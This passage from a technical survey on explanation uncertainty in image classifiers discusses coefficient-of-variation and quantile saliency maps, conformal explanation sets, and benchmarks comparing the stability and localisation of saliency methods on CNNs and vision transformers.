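| C | 0.3, −0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 114 |

The coefficient separates A from B sensibly, since all five networks rely on A and only two rely strongly on B. C's standard deviation is hardly larger than B's, but its coefficient is more than 100 times as large because its positive and negative scores almost cancel. If the fifth network's score for C were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the standard deviation would stay at 0.23 but the coefficient would drop to about 12. A score of −0.01 would make the coefficient −114, and a score of 0 would make it undefined. C's coefficient is so large that A and B would look equally dark on a heatmap with a linear colour scale.

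Taking absolute values hides the problem here too. It reduces C's coefficient to 0.52, half that of B, even though C counts for the class in some networks and against it in others.

The coefficient can also mislead for non-negative maps. A background pixel with scores 0.001, 0, 0, 0 and 0 has a coefficient of 2, nearly twice that of B, although no network relies on it. For non-negative scores, the coefficient can't exceed $\sqrt{T-1}$, which is 2 for five networks and 7 for 50. An ensemble of five can therefore look less uncertain than 50 dropout samples just because it is smaller.

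Chen and colleagues stabilise the ratio by adding a small constant $\kappa$ to the size of the mean:

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{|\mu_i|+\kappa}$$

With $\kappa=0.01$, the three pixels score 0.09, 1.00 and 19. With $\kappa=0.1$, they score 0.08, 0.70 and 2.2. The order stays the same, but C's value depends mostly on the constant. A reported value cannot be interpreted without $\kappa$ and the scale of the maps. The formula for the standard deviation also matters for small ensembles. With five networks, dividing by $T-1$ instead of $T$ raises every coefficient by 12 per cent. The simplest safeguard is to compute the ratio only for pixels whose mean exceeds a stated threshold and leave the others blank.

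### Quantile maps and clusters

Quantile maps avoid division altogether. Bykov and colleagues take, at every pixel, the 5th percentile of the sampled scores for an "Intersection" map and the 95th percentile for a "Union" map. A pixel is bright in the Intersection map only if nearly all the networks score it highly, whereas a small minority can make it bright in the Union map. With five networks, the usual rounding rule makes the two percentiles the lowest and the highest score:

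| Pixel | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.3 |

A is the only pixel on which all the networks agree. B is important in some networks but not in others. C's range includes both positive and negative scores, a disagreement that the coefficient of 114 obscured. No single pixel dominates the colour scale, and the scores keep their original units. Those units must be comparable across networks, so maps whose scores differ greatly in overall magnitude need rescaling first.

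The percentages can mislead when there are few networks. Chen and colleagues show that if a new network comes from the same sampling process as the first $T$, its score at a given pixel lies between the lowest and highest of the first $T$ with probability $(T-1)/(T+1)$, ignoring ties. For five networks, that is 67 per cent, although the labels on the two maps suggest 90. Reaching 90 per cent takes 19 networks, and reaching 95 takes 39. When Chen and colleagues built bands from 20 dropout samples with a nominal level of 90 per cent, the bands contained 82 per cent of new samples, as expected with so few samples.

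Even a band from 39 networks covers new scores one pixel at a time, so on average about 5 per cent of a new map's pixels will lie outside it. The band also applies only to maps produced in the same way as those used to build it, so a band from dropout samples can't be relied on to cover the scores from a network trained from scratch.

A low quantile can sharpen a map by removing whatever the networks disagree about, but it can also remove parts of the relevant region. On the seven harder types of electrical disturbance, the 5 per cent quantile of the ensemble's maps placed 19 per cent of its total score inside the true disturbance, compared with 15 per cent for the mean, but its overlap with the disturbance was lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.30. Chen and colleagues explain that the networks agree on the core of a disturbance and disagree about where it starts and ends, so the low quantile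 discards its edges. In a photograph, an Intersection map could similarly highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

Both quantiles and the coefficient of variation treat each pixel separately, so they miss relationships between pixels. In the example, the second and fourth networks give B high scores and C negative ones, while the first and third do the opposite. The networks may be using two strategies, one that relies on B and another that relies on C. The Intersection map combines the lowest scores from different networks, so it may not resemble any single network's map.

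Bykov and colleagues look for such strategies by clustering whole maps. They used dropout to draw samples from LeNet, an early CNN, for one image of trousers from a clothing dataset, and their algorithm sorted the absolute gradient maps into seven groups. They averaged the maps within each group and measured each strategy's strength by its group's share of the samples. In 2021 they presented the groups as evidence that a Bayesian network implicitly uses several strategies. In the journal version, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) do not claim to have identified the network's true decision modes. That caution is sensible because many clustering algorithms will divide even a continuous cloud of maps into groups. The groups are more convincing if they reappear in a second set of samples.

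### Uncertainty sets for the best possible model

The maps from an ensemble show how much trained networks differ, but all of them could be wrong about the data in the same way. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, aim for a stronger result. They construct a set of explanations $C$ that contains the explanation $\phi(f^*)$ of the best possible model $f^*$ with a chosen probability:

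$$P\big(\phi(f^*)\in C\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The best model, $f^*$, is the one with the lowest expected loss on new data. If the model class includes the true relationship between inputs and labels, and the loss rewards accurate probabilities, then $f^*$ is that relationship. The set therefore describes the process that produced the data, which makes it unsuitable for auditing one deployed classifier.

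Marx and colleagues offer three constructions. The frequentist one needs a bound $\epsilon$ on how far any model's training loss can be from its expected loss. If the bound holds, the model with the lowest expected loss has a training loss within $2\epsilon$ of the minimum. With a minimum of 0.20 and a bound of 0.03, that model's training loss is at most 0.26. The interval for a pixel runs from the lowest to the highest score given by any model within this limit. The search for those extremes involves training models on a weighted mixture of the loss and the pixel's score, and it can miss the true extremes, making the interval too narrow. For large networks, standard values of $\epsilon$ are usually so big that almost any network would qualify.

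The Bayesian construction draws models from the posterior, computes an explanation for each, and takes quantiles of those explanations. The result looks like a quantile map, but the guarantee requires exact samples from the posterior, which dropout, Flipout and the Laplace approximation do not provide.

The third construction needs only a prior. It uses ideas from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn past errors into ranges with guaranteed coverage:

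1. Draw a model from the prior and let it generate labels for the real training images.
2. Train a new model on those labels and measure the distance between the two models' explanations.
3. Repeat this many times and find a distance that about 95 per cent of the pairs stay within.
4. Train a model on the real labels and include every explanation within that distance of its own.

The true model is known in step 1, so the procedure can measure how far a trained model's explanation typically is from the true one. The guarantee holds on average over the prior, but not necessarily for the specific data set at hand.

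Marx and colleagues tested coverage on a linear regression with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The target coverage was 95 per cent.

| Construction | What it requires | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting without a guarantee | nothing further | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | a bound on the loss | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | a prior and exact posterior samples | 95% | 0.97 |
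| Conformal | a prior | 96% | 1.05 |

Refitting the model many times gave narrow intervals that contained the true explanation only about half the time. In an illustration with equally correlated features, the refitted models consistently underestimated the importance of the feature that mattered. Neighbouring pixels are also often highly correlated, so networks in an ensemble could share such an error, and comparing them would not reveal it. The Bayesian intervals depended on a correct prior. When the prior had the wrong mean, their coverage fell to 75 per cent, while the conformal intervals' coverage rose to 99 per cent.

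The conformal construction has been applied to image networks, but only small ones so far. Marx and colleagues trained CNNs on 10, 100 and 1,000 MNIST digits and computed intervals for their SHAP maps. The intervals shrank rapidly as the training set grew and were negligible with 10,000 digits. Woerl and colleagues, by contrast, found large initialisation noise in photograph classifiers, and the easier MNIST task may be part of the reason for the difference. Marx and colleagues also point to the prior. They used a normal distribution for all the weights, centred either on zero or on a partly trained network, and admit that it is difficult to choose a meaningful prior. They could not check the coverage as they did for the regression, because the true explanation of an MNIST digit is unknown.

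Two further problems make the procedure hard to apply to larger networks. It trains a new network for every draw from the prior, so the 100 draws that Marx and colleagues used for tabular data would mean 100 training runs on an image data set. The intervals also apply to each pixel separately unless the user widens them, so at 95 per cent, about 39 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would fall outside their intervals on average.

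### Conformal methods for image maps

Conformal methods for explanations are mostly for tabular data, but Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) developed one for images in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*. It keeps the network fixed and turns a saliency map into a set of pixels that should be enough to preserve the network's prediction. For each calibration image, it finds the highest saliency threshold at which the network still predicts the original class after all pixels below the threshold are set to a neutral value. It then picks a threshold low enough for about 95 per cent of the calibration images and applies it to new ones.

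Unlike earlier conformal methods, this method doesn't require correct explanations for calibration. Its guarantee is much weaker than a statement about the accuracy of the map. Even a map of random scores can satisfy it, because the threshold falls until the set includes most of the picture. Better maps satisfy it with smaller sets. Alkhatib and Lowry tested ResNet-50 classifiers on six data sets with five saliency methods. FastSHAP, which trains a second network to estimate SHAP scores in a single pass, generally gave the smallest sets, and KernelSHAP, which estimates them by sampling, gave much larger ones.

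The guarantee does not ensure that the selected set itself produces the original class. A threshold below an image's own limit keeps more pixels than are needed to preserve the class, and the extra pixels can change the prediction again. Alkhatib and Lowry found that sets built from superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour, preserved predictions at rates closer to the chosen level than sets of single pixels did. Users can catch failures by running the classifier on each selected set, which takes little computation.

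*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to guarantee, for any attribution method, that individual pixels in a saliency map are robust to small perturbations of the image. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the model, so a certified pixel could still lose its importance after retraining.

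## Convolutional and transformer models compared

Most of the measurements described so far come from CNNs and may not apply to vision transformers. In one large 2026 benchmark, gradient maps of the original ViT design were several times less stable than those of a CNN. Another benchmark found the reverse for the plain gradient, and some newer transformers behave much like CNNs. Nearly all this evidence is about stability under input noise rather than across retrained models.

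### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 saliency methods on eight pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They used the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with a pixel-accurate outline of each object, for every method and classifier. Each map explains the class that the network predicted. The networks differ mainly in how information travels between distant parts of the image.

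| Network | How it combines information across the image |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutions |
| ViT-B/16 | attention among all patches, with a class token |
| Swin-B | attention within small windows that shift between layers |
| PVT-v2-B2 | attention to a shrunken copy of the keys and values |
| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid over the whole image |
| MobileViT-v2 | convolutions and attention combined |
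| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a cheaper formula |

Eleven of the methods run on every network. Six use gradients with respect to the input pixels: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by averaging gradients between random baselines and the image. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use feature maps. Occlusion, LIME and RISE alter the image and measure how the class score changes. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the score high. The remaining two methods, attention rollout and AttnLRP, use attention matrices and ran only on ViT-B/16.

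For each combination, Nishankar and colleagues measured stability, localisation, the concentration of the scores, computing time and faithfulness. One of their two faithfulness measures did not distinguish between the methods. The table gives the average Max-Sensitivity for three of the networks. Lower values mean more stable maps.

| Map | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 |
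| Input×Gradient | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Max-Sensitivity is 3.5 times as high on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50 for the plain gradient, and nearly three times as high for SmoothGrad. It is only a quarter higher for Integrated Gradients, almost the same for occlusion, and lower for RISE, which is therefore more stable on the transformer.

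Some networks with attention don't show the gap. The plain gradient scores 0.89 on PVT-v2, 0.80 on MobileViT and 0.79 on the smaller EfficientViT, all close to ResNet-50's 0.77. SmoothGrad scores between 0.25 and 0.28 on those three. Grad-CAM is stable on Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT and MobileViT, but reaches 1.19 and 1.70 on the two EfficientViTs.

Some of the most stable maps contain very little information. Attention rollout has a Max-Sensitivity of only 0.09 on ViT-B/16, but its maps are almost flat. The brightest pixel in these maps falls inside the box around the object 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a random pixel. RISE, which has the best average rank for stability across the eight networks, also spreads its scores almost evenly over the image.

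VarGrad's 73.5 on Swin-B is harder to interpret. VarGrad is a variance, so doubling all the gradients quadruples its scores, and a few images with extreme gradients can dominate the average. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that noise makes patches near the edge of a Swin window cross into the next one, but this can't be right as stated because noise changes pixel values, not positions. They also report no median for VarGrad, so readers can't tell whether a typical image has an unstable map.

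### How Grad-CAM++ fails on ViT-B/16

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both start from the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map. Let $g_{ij}$ be that gradient at position $(i,j)$ of one feature map. Grad-CAM weights the feature map by the plain average of $g_{ij}$, in which positive and negative fluctuations largely cancel. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive gradients and gives every position its own coefficient:

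$$w=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(g_{ij}),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{D^{(2)}_{ij}}{2D^{(2)}_{ij}+S\,D^{(3)}_{ij}}$$

Here $D^{(2)}$ and $D^{(3)}$ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to the activation at that position, and $S$ is the sum of all activations in the feature map.

The formula assumes that the class score is a weighted sum of feature maps averaged over the image, as in ResNet-50. In ViT-B/16, the score comes from the class token, which gathers information from all the patches through a softmax. According to Nishankar and colleagues, this global attention lets the third-derivative term take either sign and cancel the second-derivative term, so the denominator can pass through zero.

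Software usually substitutes the square and the cube of $g$ for the two higher derivatives, which makes the problem easier to see. The coefficient simplifies to

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2+Sg}$$

In ResNet-50, the activations come out of a ReLU, so $S$ can't be negative, and for a positive gradient the coefficient stays between 0 and ½. In ViT-B/16, the activations can have either sign. If $S=-40$, for example, raising the gradient $g$ from 0.049 to 0.051 changes the denominator from 0.04 to −0.04 and the coefficient from 25 to −25. A large positive contribution becomes a large negative one, which changes the weight of the whole feature map and therefore every cell of the heatmap.

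The stability figures fit this account. Grad-CAM++ is far less stable than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16. On MaxViT-S, which also mixes information across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ scores 1.74 and Grad-CAM scores 0.29. The two methods are almost equally stable on Swin-B and PVT-v2, where attention is local or reduced.

However, the comparison with Swin-B doesn't isolate the effect of attention type. For Swin-B, the benchmark computes both maps from the final feature map, which is followed only by averaging and the output layer. There, $Sg$ is the feature's contribution to the class score, which is usually small, so the coefficients stay near ½ whatever kind of attention came before. In ViT-B/16, an attention layer lies between the chosen feature map and the score. Computing Grad-CAM++ one attention layer earlier in Swin-B would show whether windowed attention itself keeps the coefficients near ½.

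### Averages dominated by a few images

To check that the failure was real, Nishankar and colleagues reran both methods on 100 images with code that differed only in the formula for the weights, and recorded the Max-Sensitivity for each image.

| Network | Grad-CAM, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Images without a usable Grad-CAM++ map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
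| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.6 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | about 23,000 | 16 |

Grad-CAM++ has a mean Max-Sensitivity of 18.1 on ViT-B/16, but the worst image alone contributes about 6 of that. The median is about 2, so a typical map changes by about twice its own size, which still makes the method unreliable on this network. On EfficientViT-B1, a single image accounts for nearly all of the mean of 276, and by the median Grad-CAM++ is slightly more stable than Grad-CAM.

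A median can also hide failures. The figures for EfficientViT-B1 are consistent only if the averages exclude images without a usable map. If the same is true for MaxViT-S, its unremarkable median of 0.77 describes only 22 images, and Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for the other 78. Reports of Max-Sensitivity should give the median, a high percentile and the number of failed maps.

The rerun also changes plain Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16, from 1.94 in the main table to 0.27. By this measurement, the method is as stable on the transformer as on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer, but they describe the same layer for both runs, so the software is the likelier cause. This sevenfold difference between two implementations of one method is as large as most of the differences between networks in the benchmark.

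Nishankar and colleagues say that they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, but the worst image's value of 523 is possible only if the rerun compared maps that kept their original strength. Two rescaled maps of 224 by 224 pixels can't differ by more than 224 times the size of either. Without rescaling, a map that merely becomes brighter counts as unstable, even if the ranking of its pixels stays the same. A rank correlation between the two maps would separate a change in strength from a change in pattern.

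### Localisation, rankings and cost

The benchmark includes two tests of localisation. The Pointing Game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the rectangle around the object. The energy-based version measures the share of the map's total score that lies inside the object's exact outline.

| Map | Pointing Game: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Share inside outline: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
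|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The Pointing Game is too easy to tell good maps apart, because the object's bounding box is usually large and central. Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin-B although only half of its map lies on the object. On the stricter measure, no combination of method and network scores above 0.60, and VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

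Grad-CAM fails on linear attention in both tests. On the larger EfficientViT, it scores 0.55 in the Pointing Game, lower than a random pixel would score, and 0.27 by share. Nishankar and colleagues measured how evenly the activity in the final feature map spreads over the image. In 20 images, its coefficient of variation was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B. A flatter feature map, like EfficientViT's, gives Grad-CAM less spatial information.

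To measure how far rankings transfer, they ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on every network and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation between two networks was 0.35 (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.48), but between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT it was only 0.17.

Stability can be compared in the same way as localisation, using the Max-Sensitivity averages of the 11 methods that run on every model. The rank correlation is 0.75 between ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but −0.14 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, or 0.08 with the rerun's figure for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16. A method's stability on ResNet-50 therefore predicts its stability on Swin-B reasonably well, but barely predicts its stability on ViT-B/16.

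Computing time matters for uncertainty estimates because they need many maps. One map took on average 26.5 milliseconds with Grad-CAM, 480 with Integrated Gradients, 670 with RISE, 1,488 with LIME and 11,011 with occlusion. Mapping 50 noisy copies of an image would take about 1.3 seconds with Grad-CAM, 24 seconds with Integrated Gradients and more than nine minutes with occlusion. Small differences between the fast methods mean little. SmoothGrad needs several gradients per map but took 20.9 milliseconds, compared with 31.9 for a single plain gradient, probably because of batch processing and start-up time.

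### What the benchmark leaves unseparated

ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional network in the benchmark, and ViT-B/16 is the only transformer with the original design. The results show how these particular networks differ, and a different CNN might have narrowed or widened the gap. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and ViT-B/16 is among the largest. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and size, and they draw conclusions only about which methods fail, not by how much.

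The stability figures also come from one random seed and three perturbations per image. Three perturbations will usually miss a rare failure, such as one that pushes the Grad-CAM++ denominator close to zero. Instability could therefore be considerably worse than the table shows, and another seed could change the averages taken over heavy-tailed distributions.

The significance tests compare saliency methods, not networks. With 11 methods ranked across eight networks, two methods' average ranks must differ by more than 5.34 for the difference to be significant. For stability, the only significant differences are that RISE ranks better than GradientSHAP and LIME.

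### A benchmark with the opposite result

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. The study used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images, and kept only the images the classifier got right. Its sensitivity measure is also the largest change in the map under small perturbations. The two benchmarks use different scales, so the table allows comparisons between networks but not between benchmarks.

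| Map | Nishankar and colleagues: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Kowsar and colleagues: ResNet-50 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 0.477 | 0.336 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.350 | 0.256 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.773 | 0.897 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.575 | 0.400 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.467 |

The benchmarks disagree on whether the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are more stable on the convolutional model or the transformer, but they agree that SmoothGrad is less stable on the transformer. For Grad-CAM, the results of Kowsar and colleagues don't match the main table, but they do match the rerun by Nishankar and colleagues, which found the transformer's maps slightly more stable.

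Neither benchmark settles the comparison, but the figures from Kowsar and colleagues have more visible problems. They attribute occlusion's score of exactly zero on ResNet-50 to its fixed, non-random sliding window. But occlusion uses the same kind of window on ViT-Base, where it scores 0.467, and a fixed window would not stop the map from changing when the image changes. Two of their localisation measures, one based on confidence and the other on correct classification, are identical in every published row, which suggests a computing error and gives those values double weight in the average ranks. Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 also differs between two tables of ImageNet results, at 2.67 in one and 4.50 in the other.

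Guided Backpropagation also can't be meaningfully compared here, because ViTs normally use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. With no ReLU units to modify, the method returns the plain gradient. For ImageNet photographs, its insertion, deletion and localisation scores on ViT-Base match the plain gradient's to three decimals.

The medical results show that a method's stability on photographs is a poor guide to its stability on other images. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, the plain gradient's sensitivity was 0.288 for ResNet-50 and 0.070 for the transformer. SmoothGrad's was 0.853 for ResNet-50 and 0.017 for the transformer, although it was the least stable method for ViT-Base on ImageNet photographs. The medical classifiers came from separate sources and were trained separately, so they differ in more than architecture.

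A low score can also occur because the classifier hardly responds to its input. On TissueMNIST, another set of microscope images, the plain gradient scored 0.355 for ResNet-50 and 0.060 for the transformer. But this ResNet-50 put almost every image into one class. For the transformer, insertion and deletion both gave 0.391, so revealing the supposedly important pixels gave the same average result as removing them.

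Training can matter as much as architecture. IG-IDGI, a version of Integrated Gradients that discards part of the gradient at each step, had a sensitivity of 0.641 on ViT-Base, 0.153 on CLIP and 0.120 on ResNet-50. By this measure, the CLIP transformer was much closer to ResNet-50, a CNN, than to ViT-Base, the other transformer.

### Flips and brightness changes instead of noise

Results from an earlier study, *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023), favoured transformers. *COSE* compared two CNNs, ResNet-50 and the more modern ConvNeXt, with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, using seven saliency methods and five image collections, including birds, flowers and satellite pictures.

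Their score combines two quantities. Consistency is the SSIM between the maps of an image and of a transformed copy that the network puts in the same class. The transformations include flips, rotations, shifts, blur, and changes in brightness and colour. After a flip or rotation, they turn the second map back before comparing it with the first. Sensitivity is one minus the SSIM in cases where the prediction changes, either because of a transformation or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

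$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

A high sensitivity score is good in COSE, whereas a high Max-Sensitivity score is bad. COSE averages over many transformations that are easy to see, such as brightness changes and flips, which the networks had learned to ignore during training. Max-Sensitivity uses small perturbations and measures the largest change in the map.

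The table gives COSE in per cent, averaged over the five image collections.

| Map | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 |

The two transformers averaged higher than the two CNNs in 34 of the 35 combinations of method and image collection, but much of the gap is due to ResNet-50. ConvNeXt, the other CNN, was only two points behind Swin-T with Integrated Gradients, and it scored higher than both transformers on all five collections with Grad-CAM++.

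A transformer can have a higher COSE than a CNN even when its maps are less stable, meaning that they change more when the prediction stays the same. Daroya and colleagues report that the transformers had higher sensitivity in almost every case, while the CNNs had slightly higher consistency with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. In a hypothetical example, a CNN with a consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.4 would have a COSE of 53 per cent, while a transformer with a consistency of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.6 would have a COSE of 65 per cent.

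COSE is compatible with the instability that Nishankar and colleagues found, because maps that change easily lose points for consistency but gain points for sensitivity. The consistency score is the relevant half of COSE for explanation uncertainty under input changes, and it should be reported with the list of transformations. Daroya and colleagues also found that consistency fell as changes in colour, contrast or blur became stronger, but stayed about the same as shifts and rotations became larger.

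In this comparison, as in the other benchmarks, part of the difference between architectures could also come from pretraining. Half of the models started from self-supervised training, which uses images without labels, and each architecture had a different self-supervised method.

### Size, normalisation and other explanations

If larger networks had better maps, the size difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 might explain some of these results. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) examined the effect of model size on map quality in 11 models, from a DenseNet with 7 million parameters to a ViT with 303 million. They used two sets of chest X-rays, a set of cat and dog photographs, five saliency methods and two localisation scores. They compared models only within the same family: four ResNets, three DenseNets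 or two ViTs.

One study found no significant difference between model sizes in 48 of 90 tests. The largest model was best in 11 tests, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Those 11 are about a quarter of the 42 significant results, and since each model family has only two to four sizes, the largest would be best at least that often if size made no difference. Most of the differences were also very small. These results rule out increasing model size as a simple way to improve localisation, but the study did not measure stability, so the effect of size on explanation uncertainty remains unknown.

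The ViTs had no advantage in localisation either. For each pet photograph, Cedro and Chlebus selected the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the animal's outline contained, and measured the share that fell inside it. With Grad-CAM, the share was 0.458 for a pretrained ResNet-50 and 0.313 for ViT-B/16, while random pixels would score about 0.30. The poor ViT result may be due less to the network than to how they applied Grad-CAM, because they computed it after the last attention step, where patch tokens can no longer influence a score read from the class token.

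For chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, all the networks and methods scored close to zero, although most of the networks classified the images reasonably well. The annotated regions cover only 1.4 per cent of the image on average, so even a small misplacement counts as a miss. Cedro and Chlebus also say the networks may have relied on something outside the annotated region.

Details that the labels "CNN" and "transformer" conceal may be a better explanation than size. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, searched for the smallest sets of patches that give a network at least 90 per cent of its confidence in the full image. They then removed patches one by one and counted how many of the reduced sets still gave at least half of the full-image confidence. The average count was 297 for ResNet-50, 5,360 for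 ConvNeXt and 7,268 for Swin-T. On this measure ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, is much closer to the transformer Swin-T than to ResNet-50, an older CNN.

Jiang and colleagues traced the difference mainly to normalisation. Batch normalisation, common in older CNNs, was associated with networks that need only a few patches but can use any of several combinations, while layer normalisation, common in transformers and ConvNeXt, was associated with networks that build up their confidence from many patches together. Training also mattered, as a transformer's count fell from 2,408 to 468 when it learned from the outputs of a CNN. These experiments concern what the networks use, not how much their maps vary, but they give reason to doubt that attention causes every difference between the two families.

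Transformers' predictions are often more robust to image noise than those of ResNets, but robustness also depends on design details. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that a lower input resolution makes predictions more robust to Gaussian noise, and proves that a larger filter in the network's first layer passes on less of the noise. Ghorbani and colleagues' tests on CNNs showed that more robust predictions don't guarantee more stable saliency maps.

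### The missing evidence on retrained transformers

None of these benchmarks measures how an image's saliency map varies across retrained ViTs or across dropout samples from a ViT, so the comparison between the two families rests mainly on input noise. Woerl and colleagues measured signal-to-noise ratios across 30 retrained CNNs, but the input-noise results cannot be used to predict the corresponding ratios for transformers.

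Cedro and Chlebus trained every model, including both ViTs, with three random seeds. They report that the average localisation scores hardly varied between seeds. This doesn't show that the maps agree, because two networks can both place 31 per cent of their top pixels on the animal, one on its head and the other on its tail.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared the visual concepts used by transformers fine-tuned on photographs of birds. Changing the fine-tuning seed altered the concepts, but less than changing the pretraining did. The average similarity was about 0.89 between two copies with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds, and about 0.80 between models with different pretraining.

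That result suggests that differences in starting weights could confound a comparison of the two families. Transformers are often fine-tuned from the same published pretrained weights, whereas the CNNs of Woerl and colleagues started from separate random weights. If the maps of fine-tuned ViTs varied less, either shared pretraining or architecture could explain the difference. A fair test would train or fine-tune both kinds of network in the same way.

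*AtomEx* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the ViT fixed and compares three separately trained versions of the explainer, a simpler model that imitates the ViT's decisions using groups of pixels. The three versions imitated the ViT about equally well. Among the pixels that two versions both counted in favour of the class, 73 per cent fell into matching groups for beagles and 87 per cent for school buses, compared with 29 and 35 per cent for pairs of unrelated images. These percentages exclude pixels that only one version marked, where the versions disagree most. Because the ViT was fixed, the disagreement comes from the explainer alone, and retraining the ViT as well could add to it.

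## Choosing and specifying a map for a transformer

When Nishankar and colleagues ran two implementations of Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the average Max-Sensitivity differed sevenfold. Such gaps can arise because the name "Grad-CAM" doesn't identify a single calculation for a transformer. In a CNN, Grad-CAM computes a weighted sum of the grids produced by the last convolutional layer. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) describes ViT-B/16's feature maps instead as flat tables of 197 tokens (196 patches and the class token) with 768 numbers each. Applying Grad-CAM therefore requires choosing which table to use and how to turn it into an image.

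### The choices behind one heatmap

A transformer consists of repeated blocks, 12 in ViT-B/16. Each block computes attention in several parallel units, called heads, and then passes every token through a small network. Before each of these two steps, layer normalisation rescales each token's features to a standard mean and variance. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six arrays in every block that could be used in place of a CNN's feature maps.

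| Array | Size in ViT-B/16 | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the first normalisation | 197 × 768 | features before this block's attention mixes them |
| Attention weights | 197 × 197 per head | how much each token draws on every other |
| Attention output | 197 × 64 per head | each token's mixture of the others' values |
| Tokens after the second normalisation | 197 × 768 | input to the small network |
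| Output of the small network | 197 × 768 | what that network adds to each token |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | the sum that goes on to the next block |

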